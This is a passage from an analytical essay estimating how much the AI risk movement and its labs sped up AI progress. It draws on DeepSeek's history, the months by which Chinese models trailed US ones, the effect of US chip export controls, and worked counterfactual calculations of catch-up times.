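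That month, Liang explained his reasons when Yu (2023) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He said the company was "going to do AGI" and that its research was "driven by curiosity". One idea he wanted to test was that human thought may essentially be language, in which case a language model could become a humanlike general intelligence. He doubted he could find a commercial justification for the research. Venture capitalists wanted to cash out quickly, so High-Flyer paid for it.

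Liang doesn't list fear of AI among his reasons. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates a second interview from July 2024, points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor what is at stake for humanity. Two years later, somebody leaked the minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he called AGI the "main quest", and its dangers never came up.

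DeepSeek pursues AGI without AI risk advocacy, which makes the founding of DeepMind look less dependent on the warnings. Liang resembles Demis Hassabis, who also held on to the ambition for years before he could act on it. But Hassabis needed Peter Thiel's money, while Liang got rich first and could pay for the work himself. The Low Down reports that DeepSeek raised no outside money until May 2026, when it raised 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang. An enthusiast can evidently start a lab without the movement's network, but Liang founded his 15 years after forming his conviction.

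OpenAI also influenced when Liang started. He told Yu that GPT-3 had made it clear that progress would need a lot of computing power. High-Flyer began hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular.

DeepSeek's models improved quickly. V2, released in May 2024, used a new form of attention that needs only 5–13% as much memory as the usual one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, placed Chinese models at the global frontier. China's leaders seemed surprised. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and the first V4 models in the spring of 2026.

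### How many months behind?

Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding when American models were last at or below that level. On its capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The table below adds earlier and later comparisons, using data from Ding and Xiao, MERICS and others. The o1 models and o3 are OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese startup Moonshot.

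| Level | First US model | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's number of weights | Feb 2019 | CPM, Dec 2020 | 22 |
| GPT-3's number of weights | May 2020 | PanGu-α, Apr 2021 | 11 |
| GPT-3's training compute | May 2020 | Yuan 1.0, Oct 2021 | 16 |
| Popular chatbot open to the public | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Ernie Bot, Aug 2023 | 9 |
| GPT-4's index score | Mar 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
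| o1-mini's index score | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | 4 |
| o1's index score | Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, Jul 2025 | 7 |
| o3's index score | Apr 2025 | None by Dec 2025 | More than 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's index score | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | About 5 |

Individual rows can be off by several months, because the index scores are uncertain by a few points and models come out at irregular intervals. The rows for o1-mini and o1 also combine two versions of Epoch AI's data that differ slightly.

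Estimates of how far Chinese models lagged in 2026 vary with the test. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. US government testers put it eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for V4 and another Chinese model, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported.

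Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular comparison of chatbots and cost 40% less, and Axios (2026) ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), found that Kimi K3 was still behind. The lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index that leans towards short programming jobs and tasks for AI agents, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which also accounts for how hard each test is. American companies also had stronger unreleased models.

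The lag may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could reach nine months, and blamed chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distill its models to Chinese labs. Nobody outside those labs knows how much this helped, but any progress from it depended directly on an American model.

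### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. It said China was using such chips to modernise its military and violate human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

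*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls were always aimed mainly at AI rather than at the chips themselves. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and some experts expect training runs to need millions by 2030, so whoever controls the supply of chips can slow a rival's most advanced AI. Officials who expected AI to start improving itself soon thought even a short lead was valuable.

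The movement contributed to this policy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose researchers proposed detailed ways to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had once worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, and he and several colleagues took White House jobs in 2021. But many people who had never worried about runaway AI also wanted to hold China back, and the previous administration had already cut Huawei off from the most advanced chip factories. Some controls would very likely have come without the movement, perhaps later or with less focus on AI.

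So the movement may have both sped up and slowed the Chinese progress used for comparison. Its labs gave Chinese developers models to copy, and some of its policy researchers helped limit the chips available for copying them.

The controls can't have caused the early lags in the table, because Chinese developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips in 2020 and 2021. Developers said they had trained without Nvidia's GPUs for only three of Ding and Xiao's 26 models. The lag was 16 months for GPT-3's compute, before the controls, and about five months for Kimi K3, nearly four years after the controls began. Without the controls, it might have been even shorter. In 2024 Liang told his interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been.

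China is furthest behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

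The gap in production is even larger. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia can get 73 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as Huawei can, and nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. It expects these ratios to change to 11 and 9 by 2028. Together, the 2028 ratios imply that Huawei will still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. CFR calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

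Huawei's chips can already run a finished model, though that is easier than training a new one. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on these chips, and DeepSeek says they handle a substantial part of that model's live traffic. But Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Huawei gave it 16,000 of its newest chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek could get some chips in breach of the American rules.

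A shortage of this kind most hurts labs trying to build the most advanced models. If the Horinger site used its chips at 35% of their top speed, it could repeat GPT-4's training run in about nine days. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can comfortably reproduce the leader's model from the year before, which is roughly what Chinese labs have been doing.

### What a short lag can tell us

A lab can reach a given level independently or by copying another lab, and we see only whichever happens first. Suppose Chinese developers took 16 months to copy GPT-3. Had one of them been on course to train such a model independently in 12 months, the lag would have been 12 months instead. The observed lag is therefore the minimum time by which a Chinese lab working alone would have trailed. It sets no upper limit on that time, which could be years longer.

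This argument holds only if Chinese companies would have tried no harder with nobody ahead of them. They might have tried harder, because they could not have saved money by waiting for an American lab to test an expensive idea. Liang complained in 2024 that Chinese companies had grown used to better technology "falling out of the sky" and treated scaling laws the same way. Some could have paid for their own experiments if they had needed to.

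The best evidence of copying is how closely the followers matched GPT-3's compute. Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B each took between 1.0 and 1.3 times as much. Companies scaling up independently would probably not have stopped at the same point. Compute in the table also rose about 630-fold in the ten months after CPM, then stayed level for the next ten, although Google's PaLM used far more compute than GPT-3 during that time.

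The dates are similar outside China too. AI21 Labs, Google and Naver took 14 or 15 months to reach roughly GPT-3's compute, and Inspur took 16. These companies had different governments, customers and languages, but they had all read the same paper. Chips also became cheaper for all of them at the same time, which may explain some of the similar timing. It doesn't explain why so many of them went from much smaller models to GPT-3's scale.

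DeepSeek's R1 is a harder case. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning but kept most of the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own method, and on the same day Moonshot announced a model trained in a similar way. That looks like multiple discovery and suggests that the method was within reach of several teams. But both companies knew that OpenAI had succeeded and roughly how, which was a strong hint.

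The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo also described R1 as unusually fast development "from 1 to 100" rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", in an interview translated by CSET, the Georgetown centre. He thought such development could matter more than original breakthroughs, and for the economy he may be right. But how much the movement's labs sped up progress depends mostly on who would otherwise have made the original breakthroughs.

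### With nobody to follow

Chinese developers' choices before GPT-3 suggest that they would not have been the first to train a very large language model. Baidu published scaling curves in 2017 but had not trained such a model when GPT-3 came out. BAAI had aimed for AGI since 2018, but the first large language model it helped to build came after GPT-3 and was about the size of GPT-2. Much of the earlier investment had gone into areas such as computer vision, where companies could sell products straight away.

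High-Flyer is a more telling example because it had both money and an interest in AGI. Its founder, Liang, believed in AI and had seen GPT-3, and the fund's 10,000 A100 chips could complete GPT-3's training run in a little over three days at 35% of their top speed. Yet the fund did not start hiring for a lab to build large language models until ChatGPT came out. Liang said that even then, Chinese investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too big and chose to focus on applications. He blamed a lack of confidence, as Gwern had for OpenAI's American rivals.

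A reasonable estimate is that, without OpenAI's GPT-3, China would have produced an equivalent between 2022 and 2024. If compute had grown from CPM's level at the usual 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached GPT-3's in early 2025. That date is too late, because CPM was a small university project that used much less computing power than Alibaba or Baidu could have supplied. The copying argument rules out a date much before October 2021, unless Chinese companies had tried harder. By 2022, such a model would have cost only about $2 million to train, which a single interested billionaire could have paid.

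Without the movement, however, Chinese labs would still have had American companies to follow. Google would have published the Transformer, BERT and T5 for its own commercial reasons, and Chinese companies read Google's papers as carefully as OpenAI's. If Google or another American company had trained a model like GPT-3 in 2021 or 2022, Chinese versions would probably have followed about a year later. China would have shortened the world's delay only if every large American company had hesitated for longer.

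By 2026, China had become a much better substitute for the American labs. If they had all closed in July of that year, the world's best public model would have been Kimi K3, which was only about five months behind the best American one. Progress after that might have been slower, since Chinese labs would have had far fewer chips and no stronger models to learn from. But several of them already had experienced teams and ideas of their own, which China did not have on that scale in 2020, when OpenAI decided to train GPT-3.

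## How large was the speed-up?

Most estimates of the speed-up from the AI risk movement as a whole are guesses from online discussions, with little calculation behind them. They range from about six months to more than ten years, partly because people disagree about how technology develops and partly because they were answering different questions.

### The guesses

Oliver Habryka started the best-known discussion in March 2023, when his organisation, Lightcone, was closing a Berkeley office for people working on AI risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces the messages in which he explained his doubts about helping the movement grow. He thought it had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The economist Tyler Cowen quoted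 the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and agreed that the movement's influence was remarkable, though he was happier about it than Habryka. Neither gave a number for the speed-up.

Habryka's readers pressed him for an estimate. A safety researcher had gathered from an earlier conversation that he meant more than a decade, and thought that was far too much. Even if the movement had given AGI research a ten-year head start, the researcher expected a world without the movement to reach AGI less than four years after ours. Habryka answered that a decade seemed extreme as an average, and put the chance of a speed-up that large at about 3%. Another reader, who was very angry about the whole affair, estimated about five years. Someone who had helped revive LessWrong was surprised by such a low figure, having assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years.

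Two months later, the safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that people were vilifying OpenAI too much. One reader disagreed, estimating that OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF had brought ChatGPT-like abilities forward by 3 to 7 years. The reader called this "eyeballing" and asked for better estimates. Another reader thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing similar products.

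The newest figures come from 2025, when a writer published a fictional history of AI without the famous warnings or the three labs. In it, companies train the first models of GPT-4's size in 2026, three years late, but almost catch up with our world by 2028. A reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom "or any direct replacement" would probably look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind.

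| Who | Year | What disappears | Level of AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher replying to Habryka | 2023 | A ten-year head start in AGI research | AGI | Under 4 years |
| Habryka | 2023 | Actions of people close to the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's writing | AGI | 3% chance of more than 10 years |
| Angry reader | 2023 | The same | AGI | About 5 years |
| Reader of Critch's post | 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | ChatGPT-like abilities | 3 to 7 years |
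| Another reader of Critch's post | 2023 | OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Similar public products | About 6 months |
| Fictional history | 2025 | The warnings and the three labs | Models of GPT-4's size | About 3 years |
| Reader of the fictional history | 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI in general by 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Except for Cowen, these people all wrote on forums that the movement reads, and many had worked in it for years. They know its history well but may overrate its importance, whether they are proud or ashamed of it.

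### Answers to different questions

Removing just two of OpenAI's decisions gives an estimated delay of 3 to 7 years, while removing Yudkowsky and Bostrom gives only 6 to 12 months. These estimates are compatible if OpenAI would probably have made the same decisions without the two men. If there was only a 15% chance that the decisions depended on them, the expected speed-up is 15% of the five-year midpoint, or nine months.

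The phrase "any direct replacement" also matters. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. With so many people worried, somebody else might well have started a similar movement a few years later, perhaps with similar effects on AI companies. But we can't tell from the survey how many of those researchers would have worried if the movement had never existed.

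The figures also refer to different levels of AI. The reader who estimated 3 to 7 years chose ChatGPT's release because that was when the world noticed what AI could do. A delay in reaching ChatGPT's level could shrink or grow before AGI.

An estimate of 3 to 7 years seems too long for ChatGPT. It implies that nobody would have built anything similar until between late 2025 and late 2029. But Google had Meena by January 2020, and by 2021 it had a larger successor and a way to train models to follow instructions without RLHF. A company with no ties to the movement would probably have trained a similar model one to two years after GPT-3. If turning it into a popular product took another year, the total delay would be two to three years, so the 3-year end of the reader's range is possible. A 7-year delay would require every company to ignore large language models for most of a decade, even though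 Meta could copy GPT-3 for under $2 million by 2022.

A similar argument counts against the figure of 10 to 40 years. One reply was that, unless hardware stopped improving, somebody would try the same things within a decade because they would be so cheap. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. If the price of computing halves every 2.07 years, then even with no improvement in methods, the same run would cost about $420,000 ten years later, which many universities could afford.

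### Fundamentals or accidents

Some people think technology mostly follows from fundamentals such as the price of chips, so individual founders hardly matter. Others think it depends on accidents, such as who met whom at a party. The fictional history's author complained that people treat technology as predetermined, and pointed out that solar power went almost nowhere for about two decades because few people were excited about it.

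Solar power isn't a very good comparison, though. Solar cells became cheap largely because factories made more and more of them, so neglect held back the technology itself. GPUs kept getting better because gamers bought them. If nobody had been interested in large language models in 2020, the chips for training them would still have improved.

Hindsight also makes it easy to underrate the role of accidents. Gwern complained in 2022 that people who had once doubted scaling now treated it as "boringly obvious". People who first heard of GPT-3 after its success will find it hard to imagine that Google might have neglected the idea for years.

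How easily others could have replaced the founders depends partly on what the replacements would have had to do. One of Habryka's readers listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Sutskever, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis. The list is convincing evidence that others would have done the deep learning research, but it is less convincing as evidence that they would have spent millions of dollars on one general model, since most of the people on it never made such a decision.

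Large companies had the money but might not have used it well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, but names OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies that define the course of AI. It attributes this to established companies' tendency to squander opportunities. This supports the view that founders matter. But the leading companies may be only a few months ahead, so their lead is weak evidence for a speed-up of several years.

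The reader who estimated 3 to 7 years described two extreme worlds. In the compute-constrained world, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, so OpenAI sped up the models that come before AGI but not AGI itself. In the insight-constrained world, AGI requires a series of discoveries and expensive experiments, each building on the last, so every step OpenAI took early brought AGI closer. The reader thought our world was nearer to the insight-constrained one.

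A rough calculation gives estimates between the extremes. In 2015, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020, as Irpan (2024) recalls, he had changed this to 65% compute and 35% algorithms. Suppose that without the movement, better algorithms would always have come two years later, while compute would have grown on schedule. Overall progress would then have been about eight months behind with the 65/35 split (35% of two years), or a year behind with an even split.

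Irpan called splitting progress this way a horrid simplification, since new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers test more ideas. Compute also grows because people spend more on it. Cheaper chips account for only about a fifth of the growth in compute from AlexNet to GPT-4, measured in doublings, so most of the 65% that Irpan attributed to compute could also have come later.

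### Starting late and catching up

The safety researcher who replied to Habryka thought that the movement had affected the start of the race for AGI much more than its end. The reasoning, known as the hardware overhang argument, is that without DeepMind and OpenAI, companies would have gone on using AI for dull but profitable tasks. Gamers would still have had a graphics card about as good as Nvidia's 4090 in 2023, though perhaps with weaker hardware for AI. Every year, more people could have afforded to try training a large model, until someone did and convinced investors. Others would then have scaled up very quickly, because powerful chips were already on sale.

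We can test this with numbers. Suppose that training compute in our world grows *g*-fold a year, and that compute in the late world starts *k* times lower but grows *h*-fold a year. The late world catches up with ours after

*t* = ln *k* / ln(*h*/*g*)

years. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. A late world with a tenth of our compute begins about a year and a half behind. If its compute grows tenfold a year, it catches up in ln 10 / ln(10/4.5), or 2.9 years. If its compute grows sixfold, which is still a third faster than ours, catching up takes eight years.

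| Gap in compute | Delay at the start | Time to catch up at 6-fold growth | Time to catch up at 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.7 years | 3.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 8.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 100-fold | 3.1 years | 16.0 years | 5.8 years |

The overhang therefore has to be large to matter much, because a world that starts behind ours and grows slightly faster takes most of a decade to catch up.

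The same method can check the claim that a ten-year head start would shrink to under four years. Suppose our world reaches AGI 18 years after DeepMind's founding in 2010 (the 18 years are an invented figure). A world that starts in 2020 and finishes four years after us would have 12 years to do the same work, so its compute would have to grow about 9.5-fold a year throughout. But chips were already about 28 times cheaper per operation in 2020 than in 2010, so the same initial budget would have bought 28 times as much compute. That lowers the required growth to about 7.2-fold a year.

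Even 7.2-fold growth would be hard to keep up for 12 years. The claim is more plausible with a shorter head start, and the researcher doubted that the head start was really ten years. Google Brain opened in 2011 and Baidu's institute in 2013, so long before 2020 the world with the later start would have had large neural networks and people who knew how to train them.

### Money, chips and practice

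Tenfold growth is possible for a short time. OpenAI increased its training compute 160-fold in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Chinese developers later did something similar. Both started from small models, so they could grow quickly without spending very much.

Starting from a larger model is much more expensive. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Suppose a late world's largest run cost $4 million at that point, and its compute then grew tenfold a year. It would catch up 2.9 years later, after its compute had grown about 760-fold. Chips would have become only 2.6 times cheaper, so the cost of a run would have risen about 290-fold, to $1.2 billion. Somebody would have had to approve a sevenfold increase every year, whereas in reality the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Google could have paid for this, but its leaders would have needed to be very confident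 in the results.

The eight-year case is different because our world would probably have to slow down before the eight years were over. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year for eight years after GPT-4, a single run would cost about $460 billion at the usual improvement in chip prices, or about $76 billion if better use of the chips also kept helping as much as it did between 2016 and 2023. Once our world slowed down, the late world could catch up without growing unusually fast, because it would only have to reach the level at which we had run short of money. Limits on spending therefore keep a late world behind at first but help it to catch up in the end.

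Chips might also have been scarce, even if they were cheap. Game sales could have funded good designs without funding enough factories to make millions of AI chips a year. A late starter could probably have bought the 25,000 or so GPUs that GPT-4 needed. To get more, it might have had to wait for manufacturers to expand, which in our world they did partly because AI companies were placing huge orders.

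Even rich companies now have to wait for chips. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects OpenAI to need a later generation of Nvidia's systems before it can offer all its users models as large as those Google and Anthropic can offer in 2026 and 2027 with Google's TPUs. Google could shorten the wait by selling OpenAI enough TPUs, but that would help a competitor.

Developers also learn from each model before they build the next. It took 49 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with GPT-3 in between. Suppose a late developer could copy nobody and needed at least a year for each of those two steps, to train the model, find out what had gone wrong and plan its successor. It could get from GPT-2's level to GPT-4's in two years instead of four. If it reached GPT-2's level three years late, it could reach GPT-4's level about 11 months late. In this example, the time needed to learn from each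 model limits catching up more than money does, since several companies could already afford GPT-4's training run.

### The quiet history

The fictional history from 2025 shows how much one has to assume to get a fast catch-up. In it, Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the AI work. Cloud companies sell their first large language models in 2021 as a dull business service. The models spread through offices, where they write purchasing emails and answer customers, but nobody calls them general or thinks of making them much larger. Serious scaling begins only around 2025, when the large companies copy hobbyists who have had good results from training on much more text.

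Training a model of GPT-4's size costs several million dollars in 2026, compared with the hundred million or more that the writer gives for the original. The lower figure is plausible because three years of cheaper chips would reduce the $40 million estimate to about $15 million, and better methods could reduce it to several million even if they improved at only half the usual rate.

The next step in the story is harder to believe. Companies have GPT-6-level models by early 2027, about a year after they reached the level of GPT-4. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each version took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so two more such steps would take 10,000 times as much, though a later version number need not mean such a large increase. Budgets in the story rise from millions of dollars to billions, but the companies also need the chips.

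The writer supplies the chips by inventing a business deal that has nothing to do with AI risk advocacy. During the pandemic, ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others. A reader noticed that the story might need more than one change to history. Without this deal, the late world would probably have run short of chips in 2026 and stayed behind for longer.

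But the story may also exaggerate how far behind the late world starts. In it, companies take years longer to buy GPUs and refit their data centres after AlexNet. In our world, Google, Baidu and Microsoft were already investing in deep learning by 2012, before DeepMind had shown much. The writer says that none of the story is evidence, and its three-year delay is best read as an example of a long delay.

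### Combining linked causes

We could estimate the speed-up by adding up separate delays. Without the movement's labs, a model like GPT-3 would probably have come one to two years later, OpenAI's scaling study six to 18 months later, and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute six months to two years later. These delays add up to 2 to 5.5 years, but that sum counts some months more than once. Its upper end exceeds even the angry reader's five years.

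Suppose a replacement for the scaling study would have come 12 months late and a willing funder 18 months late. A large model that needed both would have come 18 months late if they could develop at the same time, and 30 months late only if nobody would have looked for the money until the study was finished. Our estimate for GPT-3 already includes the time another company would have needed to become confident in scaling, so adding the scaling study's delay would count that time twice. DeepMind's rule came out after GPT-3 and mainly affects later models.

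Adding the labs' separate effects can also give too small a total, because one lab can make up for the loss of another. DeepMind finished a model larger than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Google's own teams published one of similar scale after 15 months. If all three had worked independently, removing OpenAI alone would have delayed such a model by seven months, and removing DeepMind alone would not have delayed it. Removing both would have delayed it by 15 months, about twice the sum of the separate effects.

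The labs' origins are also linked. Musk helped start OpenAI largely because Google had bought DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Fears about AI influenced several of the founders. Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. Without AI risk advocacy, several labs might therefore never have been founded.

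Take again the invented 60% chance that DeepMind would have existed without the movement's network, and the 50% chance of a lab like OpenAI if DeepMind existed, or 20% if it didn't. Suppose also that a model like GPT-3 would have come nine months late if only the OpenAI-like lab were missing, two years late if both were missing, and on time otherwise. The chance of losing only the OpenAI-like lab is 30%, and the chance of losing both is 32%, so the expected delay is 0.30 × 9 + 0.32 × 24, or about 10 months.

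If we ignored the link but kept each lab's overall chance of existing the same, the expected delay would be about nine months. Including the link hardly changes that average, but it raises the chance of the full two-year delay from 25% to 32%.

Delays must also refer to the same date before we can combine them, because a year lost in 2014, when chips were idle and experiments were cheap, was easier to make up than a year lost in 2023. The table below shows how a delay of a year and a half, about the middle of the estimate for GPT-3, could change over five years if compute in our world keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

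| Yearly growth of compute in the late world | Delay after five years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 years |
| 4-fold | 1.9 years |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| 6-fold | 0.5 years |
| 10-fold | None (it catches up after 2.8 years) |

The overhang argument makes the lower rows more likely. The upper rows could be right if rivalry between the movement's labs pushed everyone to spend more. Gwern wrote in 2020 that how the decade went would depend on how much people invested in scaling as well as on how fast compute grew. Without a rival, a latecomer might not have hurried, even with cheaper chips.
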